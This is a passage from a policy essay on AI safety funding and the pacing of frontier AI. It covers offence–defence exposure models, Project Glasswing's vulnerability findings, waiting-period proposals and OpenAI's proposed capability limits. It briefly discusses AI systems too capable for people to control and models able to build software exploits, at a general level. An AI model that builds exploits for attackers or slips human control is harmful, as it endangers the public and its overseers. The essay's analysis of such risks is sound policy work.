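The size of the funder also matters. Furman and colleagues caution that donors could replace federal money for stem-cell research partly because the field was small. Replacing the NIH as a whole would be far harder. Clancy's *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* describes research that found that NIH support enabled the science behind most drug discoveries.

### Protective spending next to private spending on AI

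AI companies raised more than $200 billion in 2025, half of all funding for technology companies, according to S&P Global (2026). That was more than 900 times the funding for AI safety, which was about $217 million that year, judging by figures in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, an online model of future donations.

Both figures are incomplete. The $200 billion includes money for companies that only build products on other firms' models, and it leaves out what large companies such as Google and Microsoft spend from their own profits. The $217 million leaves out much of what AI companies spend on making their own models safe. Even if the true figure for safety were ten times as high, it would be only about 1% of the private total.

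Government spending doesn't close the gap. Granted AI (2026), a company that sells software for grant applications, puts American federal spending on non-defence AI research at $3.3 billion in fiscal 2025. That covers all AI research outside defence, and safety is a small part of it.

Public programmes in software security have also been small, but one produced working tools for a modest sum. In August 2025 the American military research agency DARPA finished a two-year contest, with $29.5 million in prizes, for systems that find and repair software flaws automatically. In the final round, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and repaired 43 of them. The teams combined general language models with older testing tools and released their code for anyone to use. Defenders can now put a better language model into such a system, so private spending on general AI makes the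 public investment more valuable.

Investors are meanwhile funding coding, the AI skill most closely linked to cyberattacks. A July report by S&P Global (2026) found that coding and text applications continued to attract the most capital among uses of generative AI. If Opus 5 is a guide, this funding also improves models' ability to build exploits, even if no investor asks for it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic offered defenders up to $100 million in credits, a small amount compared with the investment that had created the need for them.

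### Whether donors can still steer

No plausible donor could slow general AI by withholding money. If philanthropists and the American government had withdrawn everything they spent on AI in 2025, AI companies' funding would have barely changed. But a small donor can still change the relative pace of general AI and protective fields by speeding up the protective fields, which have far less funding. Another $217 million would have doubled funding for AI safety while adding about 0.1% to what AI companies raised. With α = 0.5, as in the patent growth equation earlier, doubling research effort yields about 41% more new knowledge a year, while 0.1% more effort yields about 0.05% more.

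That calculation assumes money can buy research effort, which requires people to hire. At $4 million each, $217 million would have persuaded about 54 established biomedical scientists to change their topic by 30%. AI researchers may be cheaper to redirect, but AI companies are competing for them with very high salaries. Some safety funders make grants far below Myers's figure. One profiled in the *ai safety funder bulletin* offers $5,000 to $200,000, which could help a newcomer start or support someone who has already decided to switch, but would probably not draw an established researcher away from a well-paid job.

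*AI safety philanthropic capital* projects that annual donations to AI safety could reach $6.84 billion, more than 30 times the 2025 total, with $3.68 billion from Anthropic's founders and $3.17 billion from the OpenAI Foundation. It also estimates that the field will not be able to absorb that much until 2033. The projections depend on guesses about share prices and how much the donors will give. If Anthropic's founders together owned one percentage point more of the company than the model assumes, projected annual donations would rise by about $326 million, more than the whole field received in 2025.

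This creates another link between general AI and protection against it. The donors' wealth consists largely of stakes in AI companies, so a boom in AI would increase the money available for safety, and a slowdown could shrink it. Suppose donors give a fixed share of their wealth each year, and a strict limit on general AI halves that wealth. Their donations would also halve, just as the limit gave safety researchers more time. A government that wanted to use a slowdown for protective work would have to provide the money itself or persuade donors to set it aside beforehand.

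Limited money is best spent on work that the market will leave undone. Companies will pay to secure products they sell, so a grant for that may only replace money they would have spent anyway. They have less reason to pay for repairs to widely used free software, vaccines against diseases that have not appeared, or independent tests of their own models. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, made five grants in the first half of 2026 to fill such gaps, including the lack of staff and methods at government bodies that test AI. It argues that the American, British and European testing bodies need outside expertise just to fulfil their basic duties.

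Filling such gaps can change which technology comes first. If a test for a dangerous ability would otherwise arrive two years after the ability itself, a grant that brings the test forward by three years makes it arrive first, without slowing AI. The same grant would achieve little if a company were about to build the test anyway.

Funders could use Myers's method to measure how often their grants make this kind of difference. A large AI safety fund could compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with equally good applicants who were rejected because the budget ran short, and follow both groups for at least five years. If the winners were still doing more safety research than the others after the grants ended, the money would have changed the field's direction. If the rejected applicants had found other funding and done the same work, the grants would mostly have replaced money from other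 funders.

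## What slowing AI does to the gap between threat and defence

A grant can speed up a protective technology without changing the pace of general AI. Slowing general AI is harder to judge, because it delays both attackers' tools and the many defences people build with AI. It can make the public safer or less safe, depending on which it delays more.

### The exposed period

Take an arbitrary scale of AI ability on which today's best model scores 0. At 10 points, AI makes some new kind of attack possible. At 17 points, it makes a defence against that attack possible. In between, the public is exposed:

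exposed period = (17 − 10) ÷ points gained per year

If AI advances 14 points a year, the attack becomes possible after 0.7 years and the defence after 1.2, so the exposed period is half a year. If governments halve the pace to 7 points a year, both arrive later, but the exposed period doubles to a full year.

Now suppose that the defence needs no further progress in AI, only two calendar years of building:

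exposed period = 2 − 10 ÷ points gained per year

The public is exposed for 1.29 years at 14 points a year, and for 0.57 years at 7 points a year. The same slowdown now cuts exposure by more than half, because the builders keep working while the threat is delayed.

Many real defences need both AI and building. The last column of the table assumes that the defence needs 17 points of AI ability and two years of building, and that both can proceed at the same time:

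| Points gained per year | Defence waits for AI | Defence waits for building | Defence waits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.50 years | 1.29 years | 1.29 years |
| 8.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.40 | 0 | 1.40 |

When the defence needs both AI and a factory, exposure is shortest if AI advances at 8.5 points a year, because the two are then ready at the same time. At a faster pace, the attack arrives long before the factory is finished, and at a slower pace, the finished factory stands idle until the AI is good enough. If construction can't start until the AI is ready, its two years are added to the wait for AI. Exposure is then 2.5 years at 14 points a year and 3 years at 7, so slowing AI only lengthens exposure.

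A slowdown that also starts after the attack has become possible cannot delay the threat. It still delays a defence that depends on AI progress, and it does not speed up one that is limited by how quickly people can build it. Slower progress would keep attackers' tools from improving as quickly in the meantime, but the example does not include this effect.

Most military defences can improve only as fast as people can build them. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) describe defence planning as having two clocks, one for a country's own weapons programmes and one for the science available to its opponents. They expect AI to speed up only the second. Construction of the first Columbia-class submarine formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. As an example of faster science,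 they estimate that at the rate of progress before AlphaFold, predictions of protein shapes would not have reached its accuracy until the 2070s.

### Whether faster science favours defenders

In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could escape this problem by developing only the useful technologies. He wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that "it is never possible to separate the lions from the ...", and that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps half a decade. Clancy (2024) quotes this passage in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* but replies that several years of separation could be quite valuable if transformative AI is coming soon.

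Clancy writes about science in general and engineered viruses in particular, but one argument applies to any technology that attackers and defenders share. New technology is expensive at first, so large organisations get it before small groups do. Most people don't want to cause mass harm, so those who do tend to be in small groups. No group outside a government has built a nuclear weapon, whereas the companies behind the messenger RNA vaccines each employ thousands of people.

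In Clancy's model, the world's stock of technical capabilities grows at a rate g each year. A share s of them are useful for defence and a share o for attack. Large organisations only defend, and get every capability at once. Small groups attack, and get each capability T years later. The balance between the two is:

defensive capabilities ÷ offensive capabilities = s(1 + g)^T ÷ o

Suppose s and o are equal and T is ten years. If capabilities grow by 10% a year, defenders have 2.6 times as many capabilities as attackers. At 5% a year they have only 1.6 times as many, because a ten-year lag leaves attackers with a smaller shortfall when science advances slowly.

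This result depends on T staying the same. If slower science also doubles the time new technology takes to become cheap, T rises to 20 years and the ratio returns to about 2.7. The model also leaves out attacks by governments. A government is a large organisation with no delay, so the ratio for its attacks is s ÷ o at any pace.

AI could weaken the argument further by helping small groups catch up. Clancy lets AI give them at once a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for:

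defensive ÷ offensive = s ÷ (o × ((1 − x) ÷ (1 + g)^T + x))

(Clancy's appendix has 1 in place of the final x. This appears to be a slip, since the formula should match the earlier one when x is 0.) With s equal to o and T at ten years, the defenders' advantage is:

| Share that AI gives to small groups (x) | Growth of 5% a year | Growth of 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.63 | 2.59 |
| 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.44 |
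| 0.9 | 1.04 | 1.07 |

If AI gives small groups most of what large organisations have, defenders gain almost nothing from faster science. The delay may also be far shorter than ten years. A downloadable model could build complete exploits about five months after Mythos Preview. With a five-month delay, the ratio would be only 1.33 even if capabilities doubled every year.

Clancy found, with some surprise, that the effect probably doesn't matter much. Bringing science forward by a year also brings forward the period in which people can engineer new viruses. To make up for that, the programme would have to cut the yearly risk of human extinction by about 2%. Clancy roughly estimates that a year of better science would cut it by 0.26%.

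Clancy's better argument for speed is that science may eventually end the dangerous period as well as start it. If faster science brings both dates forward in proportion, the time between them shrinks, as it does in the exposure example when the defence depends on AI. Researchers respond quickly to a crisis, and roughly 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 were about Covid-19. In a forecasting tournament, specialists' answers implied that the yearly chance of an engineered pandemic killing more than 1% of humanity would fall from 0.41% between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13% later in the century. They may have expected better vaccines, but their forecasts don't show how much of the fall they attributed to science.

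Clancy's overall verdict on faster science depends on the risk of extinction. The specialists' answers implied a yearly risk about 140 times as high as that implied by the answers of the *superforecasters*, people with a strong record on short-term questions. Faster science looks doubtful if the specialists' estimate is right, but clearly good if the superforecasters' is, unless one puts a very high value on the distant future.

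### Whether defence can keep up

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that attackers have the advantage in biology and critical infrastructure. A virus copies itself while researchers are still developing a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. Power and water companies often run software for years without installing available repairs (*patches*). They may be unable to shut the system down, the developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. An attacker needs to find only one flaw that the defenders missed. An attack that overloads a power grid could also burn out transformers that take years to replace.

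Hendrycks and colleagues make an exception for software that developers update often, such as the Chrome browser. This supports their explanation, because Chrome is about as likely to contain flaws as a water company's software, but Chrome's users get the repairs far sooner.

These are mostly arguments about how long people take to test vaccines and maintain machines. If they are right, biology and infrastructure resemble the version of the exposure example in which slower AI helps. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on AI development. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that no government could check whether its rivals had stopped. They would instead keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and they expect rival states to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

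Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that defence can ever be enough. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt to frontier AI. They mainly argue that defence has to succeed in every field where a single attack could be catastrophic. For example, if there were five such fields and each independently had a 90% chance of an adequate defence, the chance of being safe in all five would be 59%. Threats of retaliation don't help against an attacker who is willing to die.

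Barnett and Scher offer no estimate for any particular field, and they concede that faster work on defence could avoid some risks. For instance, monitoring orders for synthetic DNA might reduce some biological risks at little cost. But if no defence is coming, the period of exposure never ends, and the only way to reduce the danger is to delay the threat or keep it out of attackers' hands. People may therefore disagree about pacing AI because they disagree about whether the defence exists.

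### What happened when defenders went first

Software is the best place to test these views, because attack and defence both move quickly and leave records. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it also launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access to the model before anyone else. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the policy institute IAPS, describes the launch partners as mainly large technology companies. More than 40 other organisations got access. Besides $100 million in usage credits, Anthropic gave $4 million to groups that work on the security of open-source software.

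Project Glasswing did not slow the development of AI. It tried to shorten the exposed period by giving defenders a head start.

Defenders found more flaws. Epoch AI calculated that 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April 2026 than in an average month of 2025, and 262% more in May. Those counts will probably grow, because flaws take time to appear in public records. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that the latest models did a year's worth of its testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite human researchers, though the model found no new types of flaw.

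Epoch AI cautions that extra spending may explain the spike. If earlier models could have found the same flaws with the same spending, slower AI progress would have done little to hold defenders back. The curl project's modest result supports this reading, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. The model did have a clearer advantage in judging which flaws were serious, which saves people time.

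Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone installs the patch. IAPS cites a 2024 survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% installed patches at least monthly. Nearly half blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about downtime. Neither IAPS nor Epoch AI reports how many of the flaws found through Project Glasswing have patches, or how many users have installed them.

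According to IAPS, the average time between the disclosure of a flaw and a working exploit fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours in April 2026. Part of this fall may not be real. If the averages group flaws by date of disclosure, the latest one includes only flaws that were exploited quickly, because the slower exploits haven't happened yet. But even if the true figure were several days, an organisation that installs patches every three months would be far behind, because it waits an average of 45 days to install each one. If the exploit took 20 hours, the organisation would be exposed for about 44 of those days.

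Disclosing flaws can therefore hurt organisations that are slow to install patches, because attackers learn where to look. Suppose a hospital can install 200 patches a month and normally receives 100. If the number it receives rose as it did for the 21 organisations, the hospital would have 204 patches waiting by the end of May. Extra staff or automatic updates would help it more than a better model for finding flaws.

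The head start was also short. IAPS estimated that Chinese models would match Mythos Preview by November 2026 or sooner, and GLM-5.3 could already build complete exploits by September. An organisation that installs patches quarterly has one or two chances to do so in five months. Project Glasswing did not appear to include the big makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Rockwell, whose customers are among the slowest to install patches.

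A slowdown would thus affect some software differently from others. A browser company can find and fix flaws and distribute patches quickly, so it would lose some of the benefit of better models. A water company's repairs are limited by staffing and downtime, so it would gain time to replace old systems. Researchers could measure the difference by recording four dates for each flaw in a large sample: when someone found it, when a patch appeared, when most users had installed the patch, and when a publicly available model could first exploit it. The time from discovery to patch would show how much time better AI could still save, and the time from patch to installation would show how much of the delay depends on people. Comparing the last two dates would show whether most users were protected before a model could exploit the flaw.

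### The employees' letter

Calls to slow AI became common in the second half of 2026, and some came from the companies building it. In July, employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter with 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

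They wanted a joint effort because a company that slows down alone may achieve nothing except falling behind its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which two players would both do better by cooperating but each gains by defecting.

Automated research can improve a model at almost anything, so slowing it would slow defensive abilities along with dangerous ones. One supporter of the letter wrote about pacing "the frontier of the riskiest capabilities" instead. That would be far more useful to defenders, but it requires a way to hold back one ability without holding back the rest. Filtering training data can do this for some knowledge of viruses, but Anthropic's attempt to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skill did not clearly succeed.

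### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models' capabilities in general, not just the dangerous ones, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, and proposed a law with five parts. Three parts concern assessment. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing, and admit independent evaluators with roughly the access of an employee. The other two concern pace. The government could block training or release that posed an unacceptable risk, and companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

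Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time.

During the 14-day waiting period, Anthropic may not use the new model for research that makes future models more capable, but the commitment does not stop it from using the model to find software flaws or test safeguards. In the exposure example, this reduces the number of points gained per year, but defenders can still use each point as soon as it arrives. Defences that need a better model than today's are still delayed.

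Two groups have estimated how much time such waits would gain. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives results from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a version of the same project's model, so the two sets of figures are not independent:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
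|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60–90) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The first two delays come from Lifland and the last from Gould and Bostock. The total delay can be longer than a single wait because each new model has its own wait. Researchers limit the total delay by continuing to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

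If a 60-day rule delayed the attack in the exposure example by the same 126 days, and the defence depended only on building, exposure would fall from 469 days to 343. If the defence depended only on AI and also came 126 days later, exposure would stay at 469 days, because both dates would move by the same amount.

### The six-week training delay

Anthropic has also postponed its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

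The AI Futures Project estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, an estimate Lifland thinks is slightly too low. AI as a whole is delayed by only about 6% of the six weeks, because Anthropic's other research continues.

Both figures can be right, because they concern different threats. Security staff get the full six weeks to protect this model before a thief could steal it. A hospital preparing for attacks from any capable model gets two or three days. The delay holds back everything the new model can do, but the time gained goes to a defence that depends on people. According to a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. If so, that changes the relative pace of these two kinds of research more directly than the delay does.

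### Critics who want more

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States seeks an international agreement. Amodei puts the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. A four-month training delay that applied only to American companies would use up between a third and two-thirds of it, while other countries' models kept improving.

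Lifland also prefers a cap on the computing power used for AI research to a rule that blocks models at certain levels of ability. Such a cap would slow the development of every ability, including those that defenders want. But it need not limit the computing power for running existing models, so a hospital or browser company could keep using them. Its effect on exposure would depend on whether defenders need better models or more time with the ones they have.

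The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks AI companies need to stop rather than slow down. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares them to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 85. His conclusion follows if the danger is a sudden loss of control that no defence could reverse, because a delay then helps little unless someone finds out in time where the danger begins. It is less persuasive for cyberattacks, where a few months can be enough to repair a lot of software.

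In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's September essay suggested that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock estimate that the proposed waits would provide far less time than that.

### OpenAI's limits

On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on how far their systems may surpass people at each stage. A company would have to show that its safeguards work before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman and Brockman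 worried that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond human understanding.

A limit needs a measure. A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested basing it partly on *perplexity*, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reports. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text:

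perplexity = 1 ÷ (typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token)

The typical probability here is the geometric mean, found by multiplying the probabilities of n tokens and taking the nth root. A model that typically gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to 20%, the perplexity falls to 5, so lower is better.

Perplexity on ordinary text measures general ability, so a limit based on it would slow AI progress in every area. Companies could instead set a separate limit for text on one subject, such as virology. But a model that predicts text about a subject poorly may still be able to carry out tasks in it, as with GRAM's cybersecurity module.

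A company at a perplexity limit could also keep improving its models through reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text. That could be especially bad for cybersecurity, because reinforcement learning on cyber tasks is one of the two main explanations for Mythos Preview's skill with exploits.

A limit also has to be set at the right level. In the exposure example, a limit at 9 points would hold off the attack until the builders had finished their two years of work. A limit at 12 points would allow the attack but hold back the AI-based defence, which needs 17, for as long as the limit lasted. To avoid that mistake, companies would have to test for the attack and the defence separately before choosing the limit, rather than measure only general ability.
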